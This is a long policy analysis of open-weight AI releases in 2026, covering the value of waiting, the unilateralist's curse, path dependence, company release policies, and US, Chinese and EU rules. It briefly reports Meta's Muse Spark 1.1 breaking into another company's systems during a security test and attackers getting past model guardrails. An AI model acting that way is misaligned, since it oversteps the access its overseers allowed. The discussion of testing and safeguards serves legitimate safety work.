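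*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a text on economic modeling, describes the same choice in climate policy between acting now and waiting to learn more. Waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly. Acting early is better when they learn slowly and a tipping point may be close. The choice is difficult for AI because learning is slow and both options may carry an irreversible risk. Open release may spread dangerous weights that can't be recalled, while centralized control may give a few people power that others can't take back.

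Some information may also be available only after a release. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning. Their example is oil off the coast of California, where a company can't be sure how much there is until it drills. If people can learn the consequences of a step only by taking it, the case for taking at least part of it is stronger. Fisher and Hanemann thought dependent learning was uncommon in environmental decisions, since biologists can study a forest without cutting it down.

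Open weights involve both kinds of learning. Government institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public, so testers can find out what a model can do on a simulated network without a release. A release shows what criminals do with a model in practice and how quickly ordinary companies respond. But Fisher and Hanemann ask how much development is necessary to get the information. An oil company, for example, can learn from a few exploratory wells before it develops a whole field.

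*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, includes a similar middle option. A company can commit, wait, or pay for a limited pilot and learn from it before making the main decision. A developer could similarly publish a weaker model, or give the stronger one to selected defenders first. Suppose that publishing a weaker model did good worth 3 in the first period, carried no serious risk and revealed the offense-defense balance. The total would be 3 + 7 = 10, better than releasing the strong model now or waiting. In practice, a weaker model would reveal less about the balance, and many small releases can add up to a large risk.

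Giving defenders a head start may help even if nobody learns the long-run balance. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to compare two ways of releasing a series of models from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. Under public release, where attackers and defenders get each model at the same time, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 over the series, but the defender's overall welfare hardly changed, going from −13.79 to −13.22. Welfare depended mainly on the gap between the two sides, which a developer can widen by giving defenders the model first. The inputs came from a panel of language models, so the figures are weak evidence about real attacks.

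A delay can therefore be worthwhile because it changes the balance as well as revealing it. If defenders used the first period to raise their chance of having the advantage from 70% to 80%, waiting would be worth 8. A few months of preparation might achieve that for hacking, but in biology it would probably take years.

A developer that decides to wait should be able to say what it expects to learn or whom it is helping to prepare, and when it will decide again. Otherwise, it gives up the benefits of a release and is no better informed when a rival publishes.

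## Whether one firm's release decides for everyone

The argument's sixth premise is that single firms decide whether to publish a model. This is true in the sense that, within legal limits, a company doesn't need its rivals' agreement to publish. But a company that decides to wait controls only its own model. If five companies could each publish a model with the same dangerous ability, containing it requires all five to hold back, so one company's choice may make little difference if another publishes.

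### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier, imported one or two dozen rabbits from England. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm and might provide a touch of home and some hunting. Many other people could have imported rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses Austin as an example of the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the most optimistic actor decides whether it happens, so it happens more often than it should. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

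The curse doesn't require anyone to be selfish or careless. Suppose n developers each test a model whose release would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The model stays private only if all of them judge correctly, so the chance that at least one releases it is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

If each developer independently has a 10% chance of releasing its model's weights, the chance that at least one does is 10% with one developer, 41% with five and 65% with ten, even though each of the ten is as careful as the developer working alone.

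In the full model, a release has a true value, and each developer's estimate is that value plus a random error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, a single developer has about a 16% chance of mistakenly estimating that the value is positive, and the chance that at least one of four does so is about 50%. If the true value is −3, the chance with four developers is only about 0.5%, because errors that large are rare.

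So if developers can estimate harm fairly well, the curse mostly produces moderately harmful releases. If their errors were three times as large, the chance that some developer makes the release worth −3 would be back at about 50%. Their errors could easily be that large, because developers know little about whether attackers or defenders will gain more in the long run.

### What the developers could do about it

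Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They describe several ways of doing this.

The simplest approach is for developers to share their evidence and reasoning before any of them decides whether to release a model. They may still disagree, and some evidence may be dangerous to share, such as a detailed record of how a model helped design a weapon.

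A developer can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by asking what it would mean if every other developer had decided against release. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious it should be when the true values of possible releases and the errors in judging them both have a standard deviation of 1. If only one developer can publish, it should do so when its estimate of the release's value is above zero. With two developers, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1.

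Knowing what the others concluded can be very strong evidence. Suppose five developers each judge correctly 90% of the time, and a release seemed equally likely to be safe or harmful before they tested it. One judges it safe and the other four judge it harmful. The odds that it is harmful are then

(0.1 × 0.9⁴) / (0.9 × 0.1⁴) = 729

to one. A developer that understood this would not publish. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, makes the related point that people are wrong to treat the curse as something that afflicts every group of actors, however well they reason.

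But the calculation only works if the other companies held back because they thought the release was dangerous. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earn money by selling access to their best models, so keeping the weights private is weak evidence that they consider release dangerous. Anthropic's public explanation for withholding Mythos Preview is better evidence of its views on safety.

Finally, developers can keep their own opinions but agree to follow a rule for who decides. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the curse, since the decision would no longer fall to whoever is most optimistic. A majority vote also makes errors less likely. If five developers each have a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of one another, the chance that at least three are wrong is just under 1%. When each can act alone, one wrong developer is enough, and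 the chance of that is 41%.

Scientists have shown this kind of restraint before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced broad agreement on guidelines.

National laws can also take the decision away from individual developers, but they can recreate the problem among countries, because the most optimistic government will allow the release.

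A vote among developers would also leave out others with a stake in the result. A company that decided years ago that open frontier models were too dangerous may never have built one, so it would have no vote. Neither would the millions of people who would have to live with the result. Bostrom and colleagues raise both problems without settling them. They also ask whether an actor that intends to go ahead whatever the others decide should be allowed to vote.

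### Shared mistakes and blocked releases

The figures of 41% and 65% assume that developers make their mistakes independently. In practice, they use many of the same public tests and read the same research. If they all shared the same blind spot, the chance of a harmful release would be 10% however many of them there were. A majority vote wouldn't reduce it, because they would all be wrong at once. Shared mistakes therefore reduce both the extra risk from having more developers and the protection a majority vote gives.

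Companies also differ from the actors in the model, who all want what is best for the world. A company that expects a release to win customers will tend to judge it too favorably, so its chance of error may be well above 10%.

Deferring to the group can also stop good releases. Suppose a release is safe and five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. If each decides alone, at least one will almost certainly release it. A majority vote would block it just under 1% of the time, and a rule that all five must approve would block it 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the same curse in reverse, and give the vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. Central control that gave several governments a veto over open models would have this problem.

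History doesn't clearly favor conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues admit that following their principle of conformity throughout history might not have made the world better, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on that admission. But they respond that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than the failures, and that past societies may already have had too much deference.

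An example from the 1970s is closer to open weights. Only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it. They accepted that this might help other countries get the bomb, but thought it was worse for a small security elite to set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Supporters of open weights similarly accept some misuse to keep a few companies from controlling AI. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was right.

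### Whether any one firm is decisive

In the second half of 2026, Moonshot AI, Z.AI, Meta and Amazon all published the weights of large models. If any one of them had kept its model private, people could soon have downloaded another that was good enough for most purposes.

Suppose five companies each have an even chance of publishing a model with some new ability this year. The chance that at least one does is 97%. If one company firmly decides against it, the chance only falls to 94%, so no single company's decision matters much here. If all five decide against it, the chance is zero.

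A company's release decision matters more when the company reaches a dangerous ability well before anyone else who might publish a model with it. Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone in April 2026. The first open model to come close to it at building complete attacks was GLM-5.3, whose weights came out more than four months later. During those months, Anthropic's decision determined whether the public could download a model with that level of ability.

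Z.AI's decision mattered for a shorter time. Without GLM-5.3, the next open-weight model with this ability would probably have been Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November after reducing its hacking skills. On that rough comparison, Z.AI gave the public this ability two or three months early, or somewhat more if Moonshot's precautions worked. That made a difference, especially to defenders who were still fixing flaws, but a much smaller one than settling how the world will protect itself.

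### Responsibility when others would have done the same

If two factories each dump enough waste into a river to kill all the fish, each owner can truthfully say that the fish would have died anyway. If people were responsible only for harm that would not have happened without them, neither owner would be responsible. Most people would blame both, because together they killed the fish and each could have helped prevent it.

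Companies that publish similar dangerous models are in much the same position. "Someone else would have released it" can be a good answer to how much harm one company added, but it doesn't show that the company had no part in what they all did, or excuse it from trying to change what the others do. The company could offer to hold back its model if its rivals agreed to do the same, and it would lose little if they refused. If the rivals accepted and one company then published anyway, that company's decision would change the outcome.

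Whatever its rivals plan, a company can also control some details of its own release, such as whether defenders get the model first. It is responsible for those choices even if some release was inevitable.

If rivals' plans to publish reduce a company's responsibility for the harm its release does, they also reduce the credit it deserves for the good. The company can't claim both that its release saved the public from an AI monopoly and that the release made no difference because others were about to publish.

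### Path dependence

Even if one release adds only a few months of danger, an early one could have a larger effect by shaping what other people build. Economists call this path dependence, in which early and possibly accidental choices affect which later choices are practical.

The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David describes how Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his early typewriter partly to stop its metal arms from jamming. The United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines by the early 1880s. Rival typewriters didn't jam in the same way, and some had a layout that put the letters of most English words in one row.

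Then people learned to type by touch, and the first methods used QWERTY. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists knew the layout, so new typists learned it too. By about 1905 the main makers of rival typewriters were also offering QWERTY.

David identifies three causes. The parts of the system, here the keyboard and the typist's memory, had to fit together. The system became cheaper for each user as more people joined it. And people had made investments that were expensive to undo, since a manufacturer could change its keys cheaply but a typist could not easily learn a new layout.

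A technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) shows how this process can settle on the worse of two technologies. The table gives some of the payoffs from one version of his model, as presented in Puffert's *Path Dependence*.

| People who have already adopted a technology | Payoff from technology A | Payoff from technology B |
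|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 90 | 19 | 31 |

The first person chooses A, because A gives them 10 and B gives them 4. That makes A slightly better for the second person, who also chooses it. After 90 people have chosen A, the next person gets 19 from it. If those 90 had all chosen B, the next person would get 31 from B. But anyone who now switches to B alone gets only 4.

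Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck like this. If B is much better in the end, its owner can sell it below cost until enough people join, then raise the price. In *The Fable of the Keys*, they also dispute David's example and find virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than the Dvorak layout, its best-known rival. According to Puffert, the studies they cite put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2 to 6%.

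In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, early choices last but do no harm. In the second, people regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew at the time. In the third, people knew of a better option and could have achieved it, but didn't take it. Liebowitz and Margolis consider only the third a real failure, and they think it is rare.

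Puffert replies that the interesting cases usually involve poor foresight. David argued that a technology can become locked in before anyone knows how good the alternatives are. The fifth premise is the same complaint applied to open weights.

If attackers win in the long run, Liebowitz and Margolis would probably classify the spread of open models as second-degree path dependence, an honest mistake. But developers could see that waiting might be better without knowing who would win. If waiting had a higher expected value than publishing, and the companies had a workable way to wait together, continuing to publish would count as third-degree. The second condition is doubtful, because each company had reason to fear that another would publish first.

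### What people have built on open models

Downloads roughly indicate how much people have invested in open weights. Shaon (2026), in *Meta has a competitive AI model but loses its open-source identity*, puts downloads of Meta's Llama models at 1.2 billion by early 2026, or about a million a day, though that total may be somewhat older than the article. The roughly 300,000 modified versions of Qwen and Llama that Brooks counted are more relevant to lock-in, because each one took some work to make.

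All three of David's conditions apply to some extent. A fine-tuned model works only with the base it came from, so a company that changes bases has to repeat the training. A popular model attracts more tools and more people who can fix problems with it. And a hospital that has bought servers and trained staff to run a model privately can't easily recover that money.

Meta unintentionally tested how strong the lock-in was on April 8, 2026, when it launched Muse Spark, its first major new model in a year, and kept the weights private. *Life After Llama* reports that this worried developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama. But their copies of Llama still worked, and they could also move to an open model from another company. Open models kept improving while Meta, which had done the most to popularize them, was selling a closed one. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July.

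That suggests people are tied to open models in general more than to any one supplier. If every developer stopped publishing, a business running a model on its own servers could keep using it but would fall further behind each year. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument about pricing applies here, because a closed-model company could win over these customers by offering better privacy or paying part of the cost of switching.

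It is harder to say whether the leak of LLaMA in 2023 put the world on this path. The leak may have been a small early event with large consequences, like the engineer George Stephenson's choice of railway gauge. He used the width he knew from coal tramways near Newcastle, and according to Puffert more than half of the world's railways now use it. But Chinese companies had their own reasons to publish weights, so open models might well have become common without LLaMA. Meta probably had more influence over the direction of open AI in 2023 than any single company has today.

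### Meta's changes of policy

Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that open source was necessary for a positive AI future, partly because it would keep power from concentrating in a few companies (Fortune, 2025). In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Meta released Muse Spark, the closed model, nine months later.

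On August 10, 2026, Zuckerberg argued for openness again in Meta's 6,500-word essay *The Future is for Everyone*. That day Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of open models small enough to run on a laptop. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* that Meta trained them by distillation from Muse Spark. She suggested that Meta might also be trying to win political support and to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of its rivals'.

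In October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model. It can run on high-end Mac desktops, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reported that Meta had given the model extra safety training and found that it met the thresholds in Meta's own risk framework. Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

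That policy is more cautious than the essay might suggest. Zuckerberg wrote that the most dangerous scenario would be for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Meta sells access to Muse Wonder, so it isn't quite keeping the model for itself, but it still decides who can use its best model and for what. Its policy has changed along with both its view of the risks and its commercial position, and outsiders can't easily tell which mattered more.

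### Moonshot and Z.AI

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because it didn't have enough computing power to meet demand. Publishing the weights let other organizations run the model on their own chips.

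Moonshot's announcements were mostly about the product. In the press release that Fortune (2026) quoted, the company promoted Kimi K3's ability to do long programming jobs with little supervision. When it released the weights, it emphasized that K3 was the first open model of its size (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). It published a technical report and some of its training tools at the same time.

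Z.AI gave security a much larger part in its explanation of GLM-5.3. It said it needed the two-week delay to finish its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed that no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia wrote a risk framework with Z.AI, so Wagner isn't fully independent, but others can check his claim against the public record.

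Z.AI also planned to limit GLM-5.3's most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. It could enforce this limit on its own service, but not on downloaded copies. The delay therefore gave its security partners a short head start and left the long-term risk almost unchanged.

The company presented openness as a form of defense. It argued that a few closed-model providers should not control advanced security tools, and that volunteer projects and small security teams needed them too. In a post quoted by Axios, it wrote that the open world "must also have an open shield."

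### Who had a say

Of the three companies, only Meta clearly described itself as choosing a security order. In his essay, Zuckerberg proposes "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He argues that one person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had one, they would use it to make their systems more secure. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said he worried more about centralization than about any of the specific risks others were discussing.

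The order he describes is only partly pluralistic. He wants the police and military to have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models. He also wants governments to limit the production and distribution of dangerous biological materials. He would change strategy if evidence of serious biological harm emerged, but that would be too late for weights Meta had already published.

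Z.AI's "open shield" applies the same idea only to software. Moonshot's announcements for Kimi K3 read more like product marketing. A release can still weaken central control even if its developer never thought about it in those terms, and some of Moonshot's rivals did think about it that way. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, responded to Kimi K3 by warning that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", Scientific American reported.

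None of these companies appears to have given outsiders a vote on whether to publish. Z.AI did bring in security partners to use and test the model. Zuckerberg wants companies to give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can protect important systems, but he wants to avoid reviews that delay releases.

Meta has gone furthest in limiting its chief executive's control. Zuckerberg wrote that no one, including himself, should decide alone how to release superintelligence. Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. Zuckerberg controls the company as its founder, which he acknowledges, so it is uncertain how far the directors could resist him.

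A board might catch one company's mistakes, but it wouldn't address the unilateralist's curse, which arises because several companies decide separately. Zuckerberg thinks an industry-wide version of the process would help. If its members agreed to follow its decisions, it would be close to the kind of group decision Bostrom and colleagues recommend. It would still need Chinese developers to join and some way to represent the hospitals and software projects that have to defend themselves against whatever the members approve.

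## What governments can still decide about open weights

An agreement among developers binds only those who join it. A government can make a rule compulsory, but only for companies within its reach, and in early December 2026 the strongest open-weight model came from Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing. A good test of any such rule is whether it binds the company that could build a dangerous model and would publish it even if all the others held back.

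### An order that worked on closed models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license before any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, could use two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

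The administration feared that hostile actors could get past the models' guardrails. In late June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and the company restored worldwide access to Fable 5, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic also said it would let the government test future frontier models before release.

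In the same month, Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2, which was about four months behind the best closed models at hacking. The Commerce Department could not have switched that model off, even by ordering American websites to stop hosting it.

A government that controls only closed models can therefore withhold only the abilities that open models still lack. Those abilities can matter a great deal, as Mythos Preview's did in the months before GLM-5.3. But the order also cut defenders off from the two models, and foreign companies that lost access overnight had a new reason to keep a copy of a model that Washington could not turn off.

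Two people told CNBC that by mid-July the Trump administration was choosing which organizations could use the newest closed models, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 in July made American officials reconsider limits on Chinese open models. They had considered several in 2025, including an executive order making American companies that hosted Chinese models liable for security breaches. They had also considered putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign companies that Americans need a license to supply. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked these plans, according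 to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). An interagency committee approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies, but the administration held off, according to The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

In July 2026 the US government's options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models, The Decoder reported, citing the New York Times. In public, officials accused Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic by distilling its Fable model, but they defended open-weight models in general, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The Commerce Department was also investigating how Moonshot and other Chinese companies had used American chips, according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*.

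The industry replied on July 24 with the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which Microsoft published on its website. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by early August. The signatories argued that open weights make AI cheaper, keep companies competing, and let customers control their own data and models. They also argued that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that a model's flaws are easier to find when many people can examine it.

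The signatories conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and to favor protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". These positions are hard to reconcile because, as NTIA pointed out in 2024, evidence of harm may appear only after a release.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei did not sign. Three days later, he replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop the people who might misuse them, since those people are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He was more worried that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful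 models and use them for conquest or repression, which it could do without publishing any weights.

Amodei asked for three other measures. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. It should also act against industrial-scale distillation, which he said could bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones. Developers of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to test them before release for cyber risks, biological risks and the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend (alignment risk). He wanted these tests to settle whether open models are more dangerous, and he doubted the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers.

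The two sides agreed on more than the public argument suggested. Both opposed a ban, and both favored targeted legal action against unlawful copying of closed models. The main practical difference was compulsory testing, which was not among the letter's requests.

Most of the participants also stood to gain from what they recommended. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Replit, a coding company that builds on other companies' models, wanted Chinese competition to push prices down, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. DoorDash, another signatory, runs some internal tasks on Kimi. OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models, at first abstained but later signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have worried that the government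 would dictate which models companies can offer.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its closed-model business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but said that had never been his goal. His own proposals would also help Anthropic, because its Chinese rivals would have fewer chips and less of Claude's output to learn from. These commercial interests are a good reason to prefer evidence that outsiders can check, though they don't make either side wrong.

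### What Washington has done since

The administration backed away from a ban. In early August it completed a voluntary framework under which companies can submit closed models for government review before release. The framework doesn't cover open models, and under its explicit terms no part of it can be read as restricting them after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

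Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. A month later, officials were discussing a milder step, requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Reuters report *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes this as a way to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

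The firmest new rule restricts remote access to advanced American chips. The Commerce Department imposed it on November 16 because Chinese companies had been renting the chips in other countries. Overseas data centers that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). The rule is close to the first of Amodei's requests.

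Congress may go further. On November 20 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. The report compares the models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. A model could be harder to remove, since people can rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The recommendations include an American open-weight program, a list of the AI components in each product, and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

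These measures mostly affect which models Americans use. They might protect a power company from a hidden flaw or from dependence on a foreign supplier, but they would do little to stop attackers. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model. Rules about which models companies such as Airbnb or DoorDash may use would not have applied to that attacker.

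Putting a developer on the Entity List doesn't stop it from publishing. Z.AI, which the committees call by its older name, Zhipu, is already on the list. It still released GLM-5.3, and Hugging Face, an American company, hosts the weights. A stricter law could reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, but the developer could still publish elsewhere.

### China's draft controls and Europe's law

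China's government has much more direct power over Moonshot and Z.AI. Its 2023 rules for generative AI cover open and closed models, but they deal mainly with matters such as content, intellectual property and users' rights, as Özcan and colleagues note.

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access from abroad through websites, apps or APIs. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and companies exporting open-source technology would get simplified licensing.

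The exemption reflects the fact that nobody can take back what is already public. The license could matter more, because it might let officials refuse a new release. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. But a license is not a safety test, and officials could also use licenses to keep good technology from foreign competitors.

The controls are still a draft. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, a few weeks after the proposal, so China was still allowing large open releases.

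The European Union already has binding safety rules for the most capable open models. Its AI Act excuses developers of open-source models from some paperwork, but not if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, whether or not it publishes the weights. A voluntary code of practice helps companies comply. Özcan and colleagues explain that the code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before release, because they can't easily monitor a published model.

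Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). The EU AI Act also lets the Commission ask a provider to recall a model, but a provider cannot recall weights that people have already copied.

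The rules cover foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, so a company that wants European customers has a strong reason to follow them. A company with no business there could ignore a fine, and even if it withdrew its model from Europe, people elsewhere could still download it.

### Testing and staged release

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wants the United States to require tests of both open and closed models and to ban those that fail. He points to Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company's systems during a security test. When he wrote in August, Meta was planning to release the weights of a newer version. He sees no reason to exempt that version from the same tests merely because Meta has chosen to publish it.

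Tests of an open model's safety are more informative if testers first retrain the model as an attacker might, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A common objection to testing only the original safeguards is that it is pointless, because users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can sometimes get around closed models' safeguards too, which is true but doesn't make the test informative.

Özcan and colleagues propose letting developers share a model more widely the safer they have shown it to be. Vetted researchers might get a model whose weights are too risky to publish. A government could also require developers to release models in stages, which Z.AI did voluntarily with GLM-5.3, and set a minimum time during which only defenders have the model.

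Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes giving American developers the protection from antitrust law that they want in order to cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. This might win users away from Chinese models. But it would bind only companies that wanted the protection, and an attacker could still choose a Chinese model.

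All of these proposals could bind a developer in the country that adopts them. Their effect on the rest of the world depends on who is left out. Suppose that without a rule, the first developer covered by it would publish a dangerous ability in month *b*, and that the first developer outside it will publish a comparable model in month *u*. If the rule holds back a release for *m* months, the world gains

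min(*m*, max(0, *u* − *b*))

months. If an American company would publish in January, the rule requires a six-month wait and a Chinese company publishes in April, the gain is three months. If the Chinese company publishes first, the rule gains nothing.

Since the best open models now come from China, an American rule would achieve little. It would matter more if an American company wanted to publish its best closed model. If Anthropic had planned to release Mythos Preview's weights in April, a six-month wait would have kept its capabilities from the public for more than four months, until Z.AI published GLM-5.3. A rule that only China adopted would have a similar weakness. Within weeks of the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, Amazon released Ergo, which could replace it for many purposes.

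Amodei's measures on chips and distillation don't need China's consent. If they work, Chinese developers will take longer to reach a given ability, which delays *u*. But the measures don't stop a company from publishing a model's weights once it reaches that ability. Compulsory testing could prevent publication, but only if the company's own government enforced it. For this reason, Amodei wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to support it.

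### Whether China would join

Amodei thinks limited cooperation between the US and China may be possible, because preventing biological attacks with AI is in China's interest too. A pandemic started with the help of a downloaded model could reach Shanghai as easily as New York. MacCarthy adds that the two countries already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centers. He thinks cooperation can last if the shared interest is clear, narrow and technical, even while the countries fight over chips and trade.

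There are some signs of willingness. Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control when he visited the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). China and the US agreed that month to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The House committees also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, so its commitment to openness may not be absolute.

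MacCarthy thinks Washington could gain leverage by allowing only models that meet its safety rules into the American market. That might give Chinese companies something to lose. In October the three most used models on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models, were all Chinese. But the threat to exclude Chinese models is credible only if American businesses would accept losing them, and they fought hard against that in July.

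Chinese leaders also have strong reasons to refuse. Osaji (2026) argues in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that China wants its models to be cheap, open and easy to export, because it expects to gain influence from their wide use. A test that delayed Chinese releases would hurt this strategy more than it would hurt American companies, which keep their best models closed.

Distrust makes an agreement harder to reach. CSET translated a Chinese response that rejects the distillation charges as baseless and calls the threatened sanctions hegemonic. Chinese officials might suspect that a safety test written in Washington was another way to hold their companies back. They would have some grounds for that suspicion, because Amodei is asking for China's cooperation on testing while trying to cut off its supply of chips.

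The US is also reluctant. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump rejected global AI regulation and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But neither that agreement nor a channel for discussing incidents commits anyone to test a model before publishing it. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

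An agreement on open weights would be easier to check than most arms control agreements, because a company can't secretly publish weights for everyone to download, whereas a government can hide a military model. If a developer skipped a required test, other countries could test the model themselves and prove it. By then it would be too late to contain that model, but the risk of being caught might deter the next developer.

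The United States and China could together bind nearly every company that now publishes models close to the frontier. That would change as training got cheaper, and within a few years the developer least willing to accept limits might be in a country that was left out of the negotiations.
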